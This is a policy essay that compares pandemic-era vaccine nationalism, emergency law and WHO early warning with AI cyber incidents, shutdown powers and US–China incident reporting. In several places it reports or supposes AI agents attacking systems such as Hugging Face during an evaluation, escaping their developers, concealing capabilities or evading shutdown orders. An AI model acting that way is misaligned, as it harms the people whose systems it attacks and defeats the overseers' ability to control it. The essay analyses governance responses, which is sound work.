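| A strong defensive model | The files can, but running them takes chips | Users could turn it against other targets |
| Computing power | No | Its own hospitals and banks need it |
| Expert teams | No | They are already busy at home |

Computing power and expert teams most resemble vaccines, because when one country uses them, less is left for others. An engineer restoring a hospital's computer systems in Ohio can't restore another's in Ghana that afternoon, and a data centre running at capacity can't take on more work. A government could order companies to serve domestic customers first, much as the United States did with vaccine materials. Governments have little reason to keep software patches for themselves, because a country that shares a patch still has it and is safer if its neighbours install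 it.

Knowledge of a flaw is harder to categorize because sharing it can reduce its value. Software makers usually ask researchers to report a flaw privately and allow time for a repair before publishing the flaw. If attackers need 10 hours to exploit a flaw and a hospital takes a day to install the patch, publishing the flaw and the patch together leaves the hospital exposed for 14 hours.

Telling every hospital about a flaw privately first still risks a leak. Suppose each organisation told has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%, with 20 recipients, and about 63% with 1,000. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why even a government that wanted to protect everyone might start with a short list.

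Governments may also keep a software flaw secret for a less respectable reason, to exploit it themselves. The NSA discovered the flaw behind WannaCry and used it for spying, reportedly for more than five years. It told Microsoft only after someone had stolen its hacking tools. The NSA both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so other countries can't easily tell whether it is keeping a flaw secret to protect them or to spy on them.

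### Who heard about the cryptographic weaknesses

The NSA was also among the first to hear when AI companies began finding problems in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online payments and messages private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks had been under way since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and another US agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, which some intelligence officials feared China might steal. It is unclear whether every company paused.

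| Who | When they heard |
|---|---|
| US government | Soon after the discoveries, according to the companies |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | By 3 December, from its US partner |
| General public and most other governments | 2 December, without technical details |

On 2 December, three US agencies publicly warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA nonetheless told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

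Britain confirmed the discovery the next day. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the cyber security centre, said his agency had learned of it through classified channels. Whitehouse called the discovery new and valid but would not name the algorithms. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reports that the prime minister's office also agreed with the NSA's assessment and said the danger was not imminent.

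In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or exact discovery dates, so outsiders cannot calculate the notification delay.

Disclosure followed an existing alliance, with the United States told first and a close intelligence partner told before the public. No published account indicates that countries such as India or Brazil got a private warning. That looks like vaccine nationalism, but the secrecy did less harm than a vaccine shortage because the remedy was already public. The US standards agency had published post-quantum standards in 2024, and any country can adopt them without knowing the details of the weaknesses. Those details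 would help an attacker immediately.

A country that doesn't know which algorithms are weak can't tell which systems to replace first. In its guidance, the NSA listed several methods to remove without saying that anyone had broken them. Delay is harmful even if nobody can exploit the weaknesses yet. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and an upgrade will not protect messages they have already copied.

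Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that know the details, have brought forward the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. Britain has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for its highest-priority systems. A modern technology company can change its systems faster than a health service can, so the gap doesn't prove that the danger is worse than officials say, but other governments would still be right to ask about it.

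The partial warning also caused confusion. Two days before the NSA spoke, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on some of the newer cryptographic methods, after showing the results to outside cryptographers and the US government. Many experts could not tell whether the NSA meant the same discovery until Whitehouse said it did not. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply, and by the end of the week a US official was telling people that they did not need to hoard food (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). A single message with the name of the research and instructions on what to do next would have helped attackers very little.

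Secrecy may not last long. Two companies found the weaknesses independently, so a third group could find them too, and might not tell anybody. The months of silence were useful only if someone spent them preparing to replace the affected systems.

### Who could use the strongest models

Access to restricted models is a clearer case of national priority. Anthropic first limited Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of software weaknesses, to about 200 organisations, including the US government. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these early users kept their access after the government intervened.

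On 12 June 2026, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the order gave no details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It switched off both models for all customers to be sure of complying, presumably because it could not check everyone's nationality that evening.

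Some early users, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept the preview. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was cut off. Access then returned in stages:

- On 26 June the US government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026) described them as American.
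- On 30 June the government lifted the export limits on both models, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.
- On 10 September ENISA's access to Mythos 5 became public. It came three months after selected partners had first received the model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

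The export order lasted 18 days and explains only a small part of ENISA's wait, which continued for another 72 days after the government lifted the order. *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) reports that Anthropic had promised the access three months earlier, and that by September there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1, that ENISA could not use. The reason for the later delay is not public, but it might have been caution about a dangerous model, slow negotiations or a shortage of computing power.

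The United States order that stopped foreigners from using Mythos 5 also cut off American customers for two weeks or more. Vaccine export bans had no such effect at home, and India's left more vaccines for Indians. An order like this might be justified if attackers were misusing the model, but it would not keep a defensive tool available to domestic hospitals unless the developer could quickly separate domestic users from foreign ones.

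### China's draft export controls

China is preparing the legal means to do something similar. On 16 October its government proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The ban would cover core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data and from AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure.

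Those numbers make the rules look broader than they are. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the rules would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreign customers who use a model over the internet. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. The commerce ministry said one purpose was to prevent misuse, for example by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own.

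Misuse is a legitimate worry, and the draft isn't an emergency measure. But the EU's vaccine controls also left most exports alone and still let Italy stop a shipment when supplies were short. A foreign hospital using a Chinese model over the internet would still depend on a company under Chinese authority. In July, Reuters reported that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

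Open-weight models offer some protection against such a decision, because no government can take back a copy that a hospital has already downloaded. But they are less capable than the best closed models, so a hospital using one might face an attacker with a stronger model.

### Could sharing agreements do better than COVAX?

Patches are the easiest thing to share, and vaccine nationalism is a poor guide to how governments would treat them. A software company normally publishes a patch for all its customers, and a government would gain little from blocking its release. Installing the patch is harder. Much of England's health service had not installed the free patch that protected against WannaCry, just as Congo could not use most of its Covid vaccine. A shared patching scheme would therefore need engineers who can travel or work remotely, and hospitals would need to know beforehand whom to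 let into their systems.

Governments could agree to disclose unpatched flaws in stages, regardless of nationality. The people who can write the fix would hear first, then those who run hospitals, power grids and other critical systems, and finally everyone. In 2017 Intel privately told large customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, about serious flaws in its processors, reportedly before it told the US government. US officials were unhappy, with some reason, because a Chinese company might have passed the information to its own government. Deciding whom to tell first by technical need gives a different order than deciding by trust, and governments would have no time to negotiate the order in an emergency.

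Each stage should also have a deadline. COVAX countries often got doses only when richer buyers no longer needed them, and some of those doses were close to expiry. Allies that learn about a flaw only when the NSA chooses to tell them are in a similar position. An agreement could require the government holding the information to tell the next group within, say, 48 hours unless it gives a reason for waiting, and immediately if attackers have begun to use the flaw. This would be hard to enforce because other governments may not know that information is being withheld, although independent discoveries of the same flaw would provide some check.

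Agreements on access to defensive models have to allow for governments overriding suppliers' contracts, the problem that did COVAX the most harm. COVAX had a contract with the Serum Institute, but the Indian government's export halt overrode it. In June 2026 the US order likewise took precedence over whatever Anthropic had promised its foreign users. Besides a contract with the developer, an agreement would therefore need a promise from the developer's government not to cut off certain hospitals and cyber agencies, or at least to give notice and a reason. It would be safer to have a second supplier in another country, even if its model was somewhat weaker.

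Such an agreement would also have to reserve computing power. Otherwise large customers could buy up the capacity in advance, as rich countries did with vaccines, leaving a small country with permission to use a model but no computing power available to run it. WHO's member states have tried to negotiate a comparable guarantee, in which countries that share pathogen samples would receive vaccines in return.

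No agreement can guarantee that a frightened government will keep its promise to help other countries. Allies depend less on that promise if the help is already in place. An allied agency could use a strong model to find and repair weaknesses in its hospitals during quiet months, and those repairs would remain if it later lost access to the model. It could also keep a copy of the model in its own data centre, though every extra copy increases the risk of theft.

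## Do proposed emergency powers over AI avoid the pandemic's mistakes?

A government needs legal power to order that a model be stopped, or kept running for its hospitals. In 2020 most governments found or created emergency powers within weeks, but they often did so badly. They introduced some powers late and with almost no scrutiny, police and citizens couldn't tell what was legal, and several measures outlasted the reason for them.

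### Emergency law in the pandemic

Boris Johnson told people in Britain to stay at home on 23 March 2020. In England the instruction had no legal force until 1 pm on 26 March, when the health secretary made regulations under a 1984 public health act. The House of Commons first debated them on 4 May, after the government had already amended them. A parliamentary committee later counted at least 65 changes to the rules in about a year.

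The Coronavirus Act was a separate law, more than 300 pages long. MPs took it through all its stages in one day without a vote, and it came into force on 25 March. It covered matters as different as video hearings, the return of retired nurses and the detention of people who might be infectious. Most of its temporary powers expired after two years, and MPs could vote every six months on whether to keep them. But they had to keep or drop them all together, so an MP could not vote against the detention powers without also voting against the help for hospitals.

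The limits confused the people who had to enforce them. Johnson had told everyone to exercise no more than once a day, but the English regulations set no such limit. In May 2020 prosecutors reviewed the first 44 charges under the Coronavirus Act and found all of them wrong. Police had used a power meant for potentially infectious people without evidence that those charged were infectious.

Hungary's government went much further. Under the constitution, its emergency decrees lapsed after 15 days unless parliament extended them. On 30 March 2020 parliament passed a law extending them in advance for as long as the emergency lasted, with no end date. The law also made spreading falsehoods that hindered the response punishable by up to five years in prison. Parliament could withdraw the powers, but the governing party held two-thirds of the seats. One decree created a special economic zone around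 a Samsung factory in Göd, moving its tax income from the opposition-run town to a county run by the governing party.

That law ended in June 2020, earlier than many critics had expected. But the government declared a new emergency that autumn, and in May 2022 it replaced the pandemic emergency with one that cited the war in Ukraine.

V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that measures democracy, looked for this pattern worldwide. In *Pandemic backsliding* (2021), Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues scored 144 countries on violations of democratic standards, such as emergency measures without a time limit, restrictions on the legislature, abusive enforcement and curbs on the media. They found no sign that governments with more violations had fewer Covid deaths. Authoritarian governments may have hidden deaths, so the comparison is imperfect, but it doesn't support the idea that safeguards lead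 to more deaths.

An older study, *Autocratization by Decree* by Lührmann and Rooney, found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The crises themselves may explain some of that difference, but the figure is still a reason to define emergency powers over AI narrowly, since a government can declare an emergency over a danger that few voters can judge.

Even in an established democracy, an emergency measure can outlast the reason for it. In March 2020 the US health authorities issued a public health order, known as Title 42, that let border officers expel migrants. In April 2022 the authorities decided the order was no longer necessary, but a court stopped them from ending it, and the expulsions continued until May 2023.

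### Acting fast under ordinary law

Taiwan and South Korea responded quickly without declaring a constitutional state of emergency, using disease-control laws they had revised after earlier outbreaks. Germany also used its ordinary infection law. Its restrictions at first rested on a vague general clause, so in November 2020 parliament listed the permitted measures, required the authorities to give reasons, and made most orders lapse after four weeks unless renewed.

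Ordinary law has its own weaknesses. In February 2020 Taiwan passed a special act that let the head of its command centre take whatever measures were "necessary", which left the limits almost entirely to that official. In New Zealand, the High Court ruled in August 2020 that the first nine days of lockdown had been justified but unlawful, because the government had told people to stay at home before making a valid order requiring it. Spain's Constitutional Court took 16 months to rule that the country's first lockdown had used the wrong type of emergency. That was too late to help people who had stayed indoors, although those who had paid fines could still benefit.

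Having a law ready therefore seems to matter more than whether it is called an emergency law. In 2020 Britain did not use its emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004. The Act lets ministers make regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, such as by disrupting health services, energy, money or communications. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days. Ministers judged that they had time to pass an ordinary bill instead, and so avoided these tighter limits.

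An AI agent attacking hospitals would probably meet the conditions of that act. Ministers might then be able to close a British data centre, but officials would have to write the order during the attack. No court has decided how far the power reaches.

### What the AI proposals would allow

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposed more specific powers in a report of September 2025. According to a summary by Nathan Gevao of the law firm Burges Salmon, the report says a future AI bill should let the government obtain information from AI companies in a crisis, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. The centre borrowed this structure from Britain's biological security strategy. It also wants regular readiness tests that include leading AI companies. Its argument that the government lacks the powers it needs is slightly too strong given the 2004 act, but existing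 powers may be of little use if nobody has prepared to use them.

British MPs proposed a narrower power in spring 2026. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. It would let a minister turn off data centres or AI systems that posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. Operators would have to install the equipment needed to comply and hold regular emergency exercises. The minister would give as much notice as possible, and an operator could challenge the decision in the High Court.

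Eleven MPs supported the amendment, but the government did not endorse it. POST, Parliament's science office, recorded that the bill was at report stage in the Commons in May and moved into the next session. It is unclear what happened to the amendment, but ministers are unlikely to have adopted it. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that they were still struggling in October to agree how far AI rules should go. ControlAI, the campaign group behind the amendment, has also drafted a broader *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would ban the development of superintelligence outright.

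The European Commission's existing legal powers over AI are for supervising a market, with an exception for emergencies. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information and examine models. Article 93 of the AI Act also allows it to require a company to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can order a company to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, though the Commission can skip this step when the matter is urgent.

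California's plan is newer and less settled. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations from its Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts and the state's emergency office. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), companies would need independently verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

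The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Khari Johnson, 2026). The proposals are only recommendations, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing* (Newsroom America, 2026).

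The main U.S. federal proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in Congress on 23 July. Its draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so the bill was not a reaction to that news. According to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down.

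The secretary of homeland security would decide when to use this ability, after consulting the director of national intelligence and the commerce secretary. *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, an article on Lieu's website, lists the possible triggers:

- an AI system conceals its capabilities or tries to evade a shutdown order
- its conduct leads to at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
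- its developer loses control of it.

The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model above a certain size, and would fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. A company at that minimum earns about $1.4 million a day from the model, so the maximum daily fine would equal about two weeks of that revenue. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would take in that much in less than four hours. A very large developer might therefore prefer to pay the fine for a day or two while it argued with the government.

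China has put AI into its general system for emergencies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, a national standards committee issued guidelines that sort incidents at generative AI services into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidelines divide incident management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, the same four phases that China's emergency law uses for floods and epidemics.

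The guidelines mostly set out what companies should do, and their legal force comes from older laws. China's cybersecurity law, for example, lets the central government approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular area.

In the table, a dash marks a point that is still unclear.

| | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | UK amendment | EU AI Act | California's recommendations | US AI Kill Switch Act | China's emergency system |
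|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An acute AI incident | "Catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security | Breach of the Act, or serious concern about a systemic risk | An emergency in which a company refuses to contain its system | 10 deaths, $100 million in damage, evasion of shutdown or loss of control | Four levels of severity |
| Who decides | The government | Secretary of State | European Commission | State officials | Secretary of homeland security | National or local government |
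| What may be ordered | Information, company action, limits on access | Shutdown of data centres or AI systems | Risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Immediate shutdown | Throttling, suspension or shutdown | Broad emergency measures, including network limits |
| Deadline | – | As much notice as possible | Usually 10 working days to respond, less if urgent | Immediate once ordered | – | – |
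| Rehearsal | Regular tests with AI companies | Regular exercises at data centres | None required | Verified shutdown procedures | Shutdown ability must be maintained | Drills under the general emergency law |
| Expiry | – | Restart after repairs and new monitoring | No fixed date | – | – | When the danger has passed |
| Court review | Ordinary judicial review | High Court challenge | EU courts | Ordinary state courts | Ordinary federal courts | Weak, because courts answer to the Communist Party |
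| Reach abroad | – | Data centres in Britain only | Foreign companies that offer models in the EU | – | – | Mainly services in China |

### Late again?

Of these powers, only the EU's and China's are in force. The British government has not introduced a bill to enact the proposals there, and California's recommendations need a law. Lieu, who is about to chair the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before new members take their seats in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). After that, the bill would depend on a Congress controlled by Democrats and a president who threatened to become "Mr. Veto" if they won. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, notes that AI is one of the few subjects with support in both parties, so the bill's chances are better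 than that threat suggests.

Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argued after the summer's incidents that governments need well-defined response powers before the next major incident. The pandemic supports that view. If an AI emergency comes before those powers exist, legislators will probably pass a law in a few days, as British MPs did in March 2020. A parliament can debate a shutdown power calmly in an ordinary month, and is much more likely to notice a missing expiry date.

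Even a law already in force can act too late if its trigger takes too long to meet. Suppose an agent has caused $1 million in damage and the total doubles every six hours. The damage passes the Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold after about 40 hours. If officials then take a day to confirm the figure and issue the order, the damage reaches $1.6 billion. The triggers for evading shutdown and loss of control are better because neither requires anyone to add up losses first.

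The bill probably would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody died, and nothing suggests damage near $100 million. OpenAI could still stop its agents, so it had not lost control of them under the strict definition. Tom's Hardware also describes the order as applying to a deployed model, while these agents were part of an internal evaluation.

California's emergency power would apply only if the company refuses to act, which is a good protection against heavy-handed officials. But the power would not have shortened any of the known delays of 2026, because no developer is known to have refused an order to stop. The developers either had not noticed what their agents were doing or had seen an alert and thought it minor. A state can't ask a company to contain an incident that neither of them knows about, so this power depends almost entirely on the reporting rules.

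China's four severity levels avoid the on-or-off alarm that hampered WHO in January 2020. But China already had an emergency law and graded alerts when Covid-19 appeared, and Wuhan's mayor still said on state television on 27 January 2020 that he could release information only with authorisation from above. Zhang and colleagues focus on the earlier stages, comparing their proposals to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. They want developers to commit in advance to specific safety measures for each dangerous ability a model develops. That would give officials clearer warning signs, but it wouldn't make local officials more willing to report them.

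### Shutting down the wrong model

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that an ordered shutdown would interrupt businesses that rely on the model. Hospitals and banks may rely on it too. The concern is realistic, since Anthropic switched off two models for all users after the US order of June 2026. If an official had wrongly blamed an AI model for the outages that November and ordered it shut down, the shutdown might have caused another failure.

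A shutdown order is worth the risk of a mistake if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that the model is causing the harm, *H* is the harm a shutdown would prevent if it is, and *C* is the cost of the shutdown. Suppose switching off a model for a day costs $50 million and would prevent $1 billion in harm if the model is the cause. Officials should then act if they think there is more than a 5% chance that they have the right model. If they can prevent the same harm by stopping one agent's run at a cost of $50,000, any chance above 0.005% is enough.

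These figures are invented, and nobody can quantify every consequence of cutting off a hospital, but the gap between them shows why it matters which orders officials can give. Officials who can only shut down everything will wait for strong evidence, as ministers did with lockdowns. A power to throttle a model or stop a single run would let them act on a suspicion. The Kill Switch Act and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's proposals both allow such partial measures.

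California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a useful provision that would have made developers consider whether a full shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Newsom revived the shutdown idea in September 2026, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. A new law could require each developer to keep a list of essential users and a plan for moving them to another model. The exercises in the British amendment could test that plan, and a hospital would learn beforehand which of its systems stop working without AI.

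Being able to undo a mistaken order is just as important. Under the British amendment, a data centre must take corrective measures and add monitoring before it can reopen. This makes sense after a real incident, but it could prolong a shutdown ordered by mistake, because the operator would have no fault to correct.

### Political abuse

A minister with the power to switch off dangerous AI models can also use it against models that are politically inconvenient. For example, a week before an election, a government might decide that a chatbot's answers about corruption threaten national security. China set a technical precedent after riots in 2009, when the authorities cut off most of Xinjiang's internet access for about ten months.

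The wording of the trigger is the first defence. "Catastrophic risk" and "national security" give wide discretion to the minister, who under the British amendment would both judge the danger and give the order. A list of technical events, such as an AI agent entering hospital computers without permission, is harder to stretch to cover political speech, but it will miss some new kinds of danger. A law could therefore add a broader trigger for unforeseen events, with orders that expire sooner and require a second person's consent.

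That second person need not be a politician. A proposed California ballot measure, summarised by the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, would let a commission issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm. A commission is harder for a governor to direct, at least if the governor cannot dismiss its members. But it may be slower, and the companies it regulates will try to influence it. The Kill Switch Act's duty to consult two other officials is a weaker check, because all three serve the same president.

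Expiry dates seem to have had the least attention. California's governor advertised four new features of the state's plan, and none of them concerned how a shutdown would end. Germany's four-week rule was sensible for a virus, but a developer can restart a model in minutes, so an order could lapse after three days unless the government renewed it and published its reasons. If the danger remained, renewal would take a few hours of an official's time. After several renewals, the legislature should have to vote on that order alone, so that members don't face the all-or-nothing choice that British MPs had.

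Courts can help if they are quick. A challenge in the High Court does little for a company if it is heard after the company's customers have left, and the Spanish ruling came long after the lockdown had ended. A judge with security clearance could review each order within 48 hours, while the order stayed in force. The judge might still defer to officials who say they have secret evidence. A court also can't test a reason the government hasn't stated, and the US order of June 2026 gave Anthropic no details of the security concern.

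Governments without such a power still act in an emergency by stretching the laws they have, as the United States did with its export rules in June. Those laws were not written with a model shutdown in mind. Some opponents will conclude that no government should have such a power, but withholding it would leave governments relying on those laws.

### Models that nobody can switch off

Emergency powers over developers do not work on open-weight models. SB 1047's shutdown duty reflected this limit, covering only copies the developer controlled. The same problem arises if someone steals a closed model, which is one reason Somani and colleagues want governments to help developers protect their models' parameters.

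The British amendment applies to data centres, so a minister could turn off an open-weight model running in one without finding out who made it. But the power would not cover data centres abroad, and an agent attacking British hospitals might well run in Virginia. TIME suggested that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's ideas could spread to other countries with limited jurisdiction over AI companies. These countries could make access to their markets depend on cooperation, as the EU does, but that works only with companies that want to sell there.

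None of the six approaches can reach a group with its own hardware. In *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, Jess Whittlestone and Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience accept that powerful models could spread widely within a few years and argue for preparing on that assumption. Against such a group, a government needs powers over the targets of an attack as well as its source. It could order hospitals to disconnect certain systems, or internet companies to block the attacker's servers. Such orders resemble the public health measures of 2020 and would need the same protections against vague wording and indefinite renewal.

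## Would an international early-warning system for AI work better than the one for disease?

An emergency order is of little use if the government learns of the danger after the damage is done. The first people to notice an AI incident may be in another country, and they have to be willing to report it. When South African scientists promptly reported a new coronavirus variant in November 2021, other countries responded with travel restrictions that harmed South Africa.

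### The price of reporting Omicron

The scientists announced on 25 November that they had found a variant with an unusually large number of mutations. That evening the British government said it would stop flights from six southern African countries at noon the next day. WHO named the variant Omicron on 26 November and advised against travel bans, but dozens of countries imposed them within days.

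The bans did little to keep Omicron out. Dutch scientists soon found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before the South African announcement, and Britain confirmed its first cases on 27 November. Tulio de Oliveira, who led much of South Africa's genetic sequencing, warned that the loss of flights was holding up chemicals his laboratories needed to track the variant. The country's foreign ministry called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing".

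Suppose a country that reports an outbreak would lose $400 million to travel bans. If it hid the outbreak and was exposed, it would face the same bans and lose another $100 million through lost trust. Hiding the outbreak then costs less on average unless the chance of exposure is above 80% (400/500). If the bans cost only $100 million, that threshold falls to 50% (100/200). These numbers are invented, and they leave out the harm that a hidden outbreak does to the country's own people. But they illustrate why countries would have more reason to report early if reporting cost them less or exposure were more likely.

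OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 roughly fits this. It told Hugging Face, which was already investigating, much more quickly than it told Services Australia, which had noticed nothing.

South Africa itself fits this pattern less well, because its scientists reported Omicron quickly even though travel bans were predictable, and in April 2022 they announced two more variants, BA.4 and BA.5. Scientists get credit for publishing a discovery, while hotels and airlines bear most of the cost. An engineer who finds that an AI agent has escaped is in a worse position, because disclosing it would hurt the engineer's own employer.

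### What governments have repaired since Covid-19

WHO's member states amended the health treaty in June 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025. The amendments added a second level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". The Director-General can declare one when a communicable disease is spreading, or is likely to spread, widely across several countries and threatens to overwhelm their health systems and cause substantial social or economic disruption. The situation must also require rapid, coordinated international action.

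This level would have given WHO a further step to take in February 2020. It would not have helped the committee that split in January, because the new level is above the old alarm. Negotiators had discussed an "early action alert" for events that didn't yet justify the old alarm, but left it out of the final text.

The amendments also do little for a country in South Africa's position. They set up a mechanism to help poorer countries find money for surveillance and response, but no government has to compensate a country that loses trade after reporting an outbreak.

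The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted on 20 May 2025, comes closer to rewarding those who share information. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production of vaccines, tests and treatments available to WHO, at least half of it free. Negotiators still have to settle how this exchange works in an annex, including who must sign a contract before using the samples or data. They were supposed to finish the annex by May 2026 but have not.

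The annex that would reward early sharing is holding up the rest of the reform. No country can sign the agreement until member states adopt the annex, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 have ratified it. Even a finished annex might not change the incentives much, since the 20% promise applies only in a pandemic emergency. A country that reports a small outbreak in time for others to contain it could still face travel bans and not receive the promised vaccines.

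The United States rejected the treaty amendments in July 2025, and its withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026. It is unclear whether the older version of the treaty still binds the United States. China remains a WHO member and supported the Pandemic Agreement.

### A line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but they have published almost nothing about how they will do it. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September 2026. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*).

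President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to the idea that week. The Chinese account, People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists an AI dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" together as one of eight items. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

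By mid-November neither the US nor China had said who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack. The two governments also use different names for the subject. The White House calls the talks a dialogue on "super intelligence", its preferred term for AI.

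China would have good reason to expect punishment for reporting. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent then called for a continued American lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A Chinese official who admitted that a Chinese model had escaped would give Washington an argument for another restriction. American officials might hesitate too, since a detailed warning could reveal to a rival what an unreleased model can do. EconoTimes reported that Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information.

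A near miss in spring 2026 shows what the channel could and couldn't do. According to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026), an intelligence report wrongly suggested, based on a chatbot's answer, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying materials for a nuclear weapons programme. Unnamed sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials re-examined the report and found that AI had written at least part of it.

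A channel for AI incidents would not have prevented the mistake, because until that second look nobody knew there was an AI incident to report. It might have helped after a boarding, when American officials would have had to convince Beijing that they had made an error, but only if the Chinese side answered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. American and Chinese security experts have proposed a separate military hotline for AI accidents, but neither government has publicly endorsed it.

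The dialogue may matter more than the line. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides planned to share methods for testing models. Officials who have worked together on tests are more likely to believe each other's warnings. But *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when Trump agreed to the alerts in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

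Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Trump opposed global regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. It is unclear whether the channel between the two countries is working yet.

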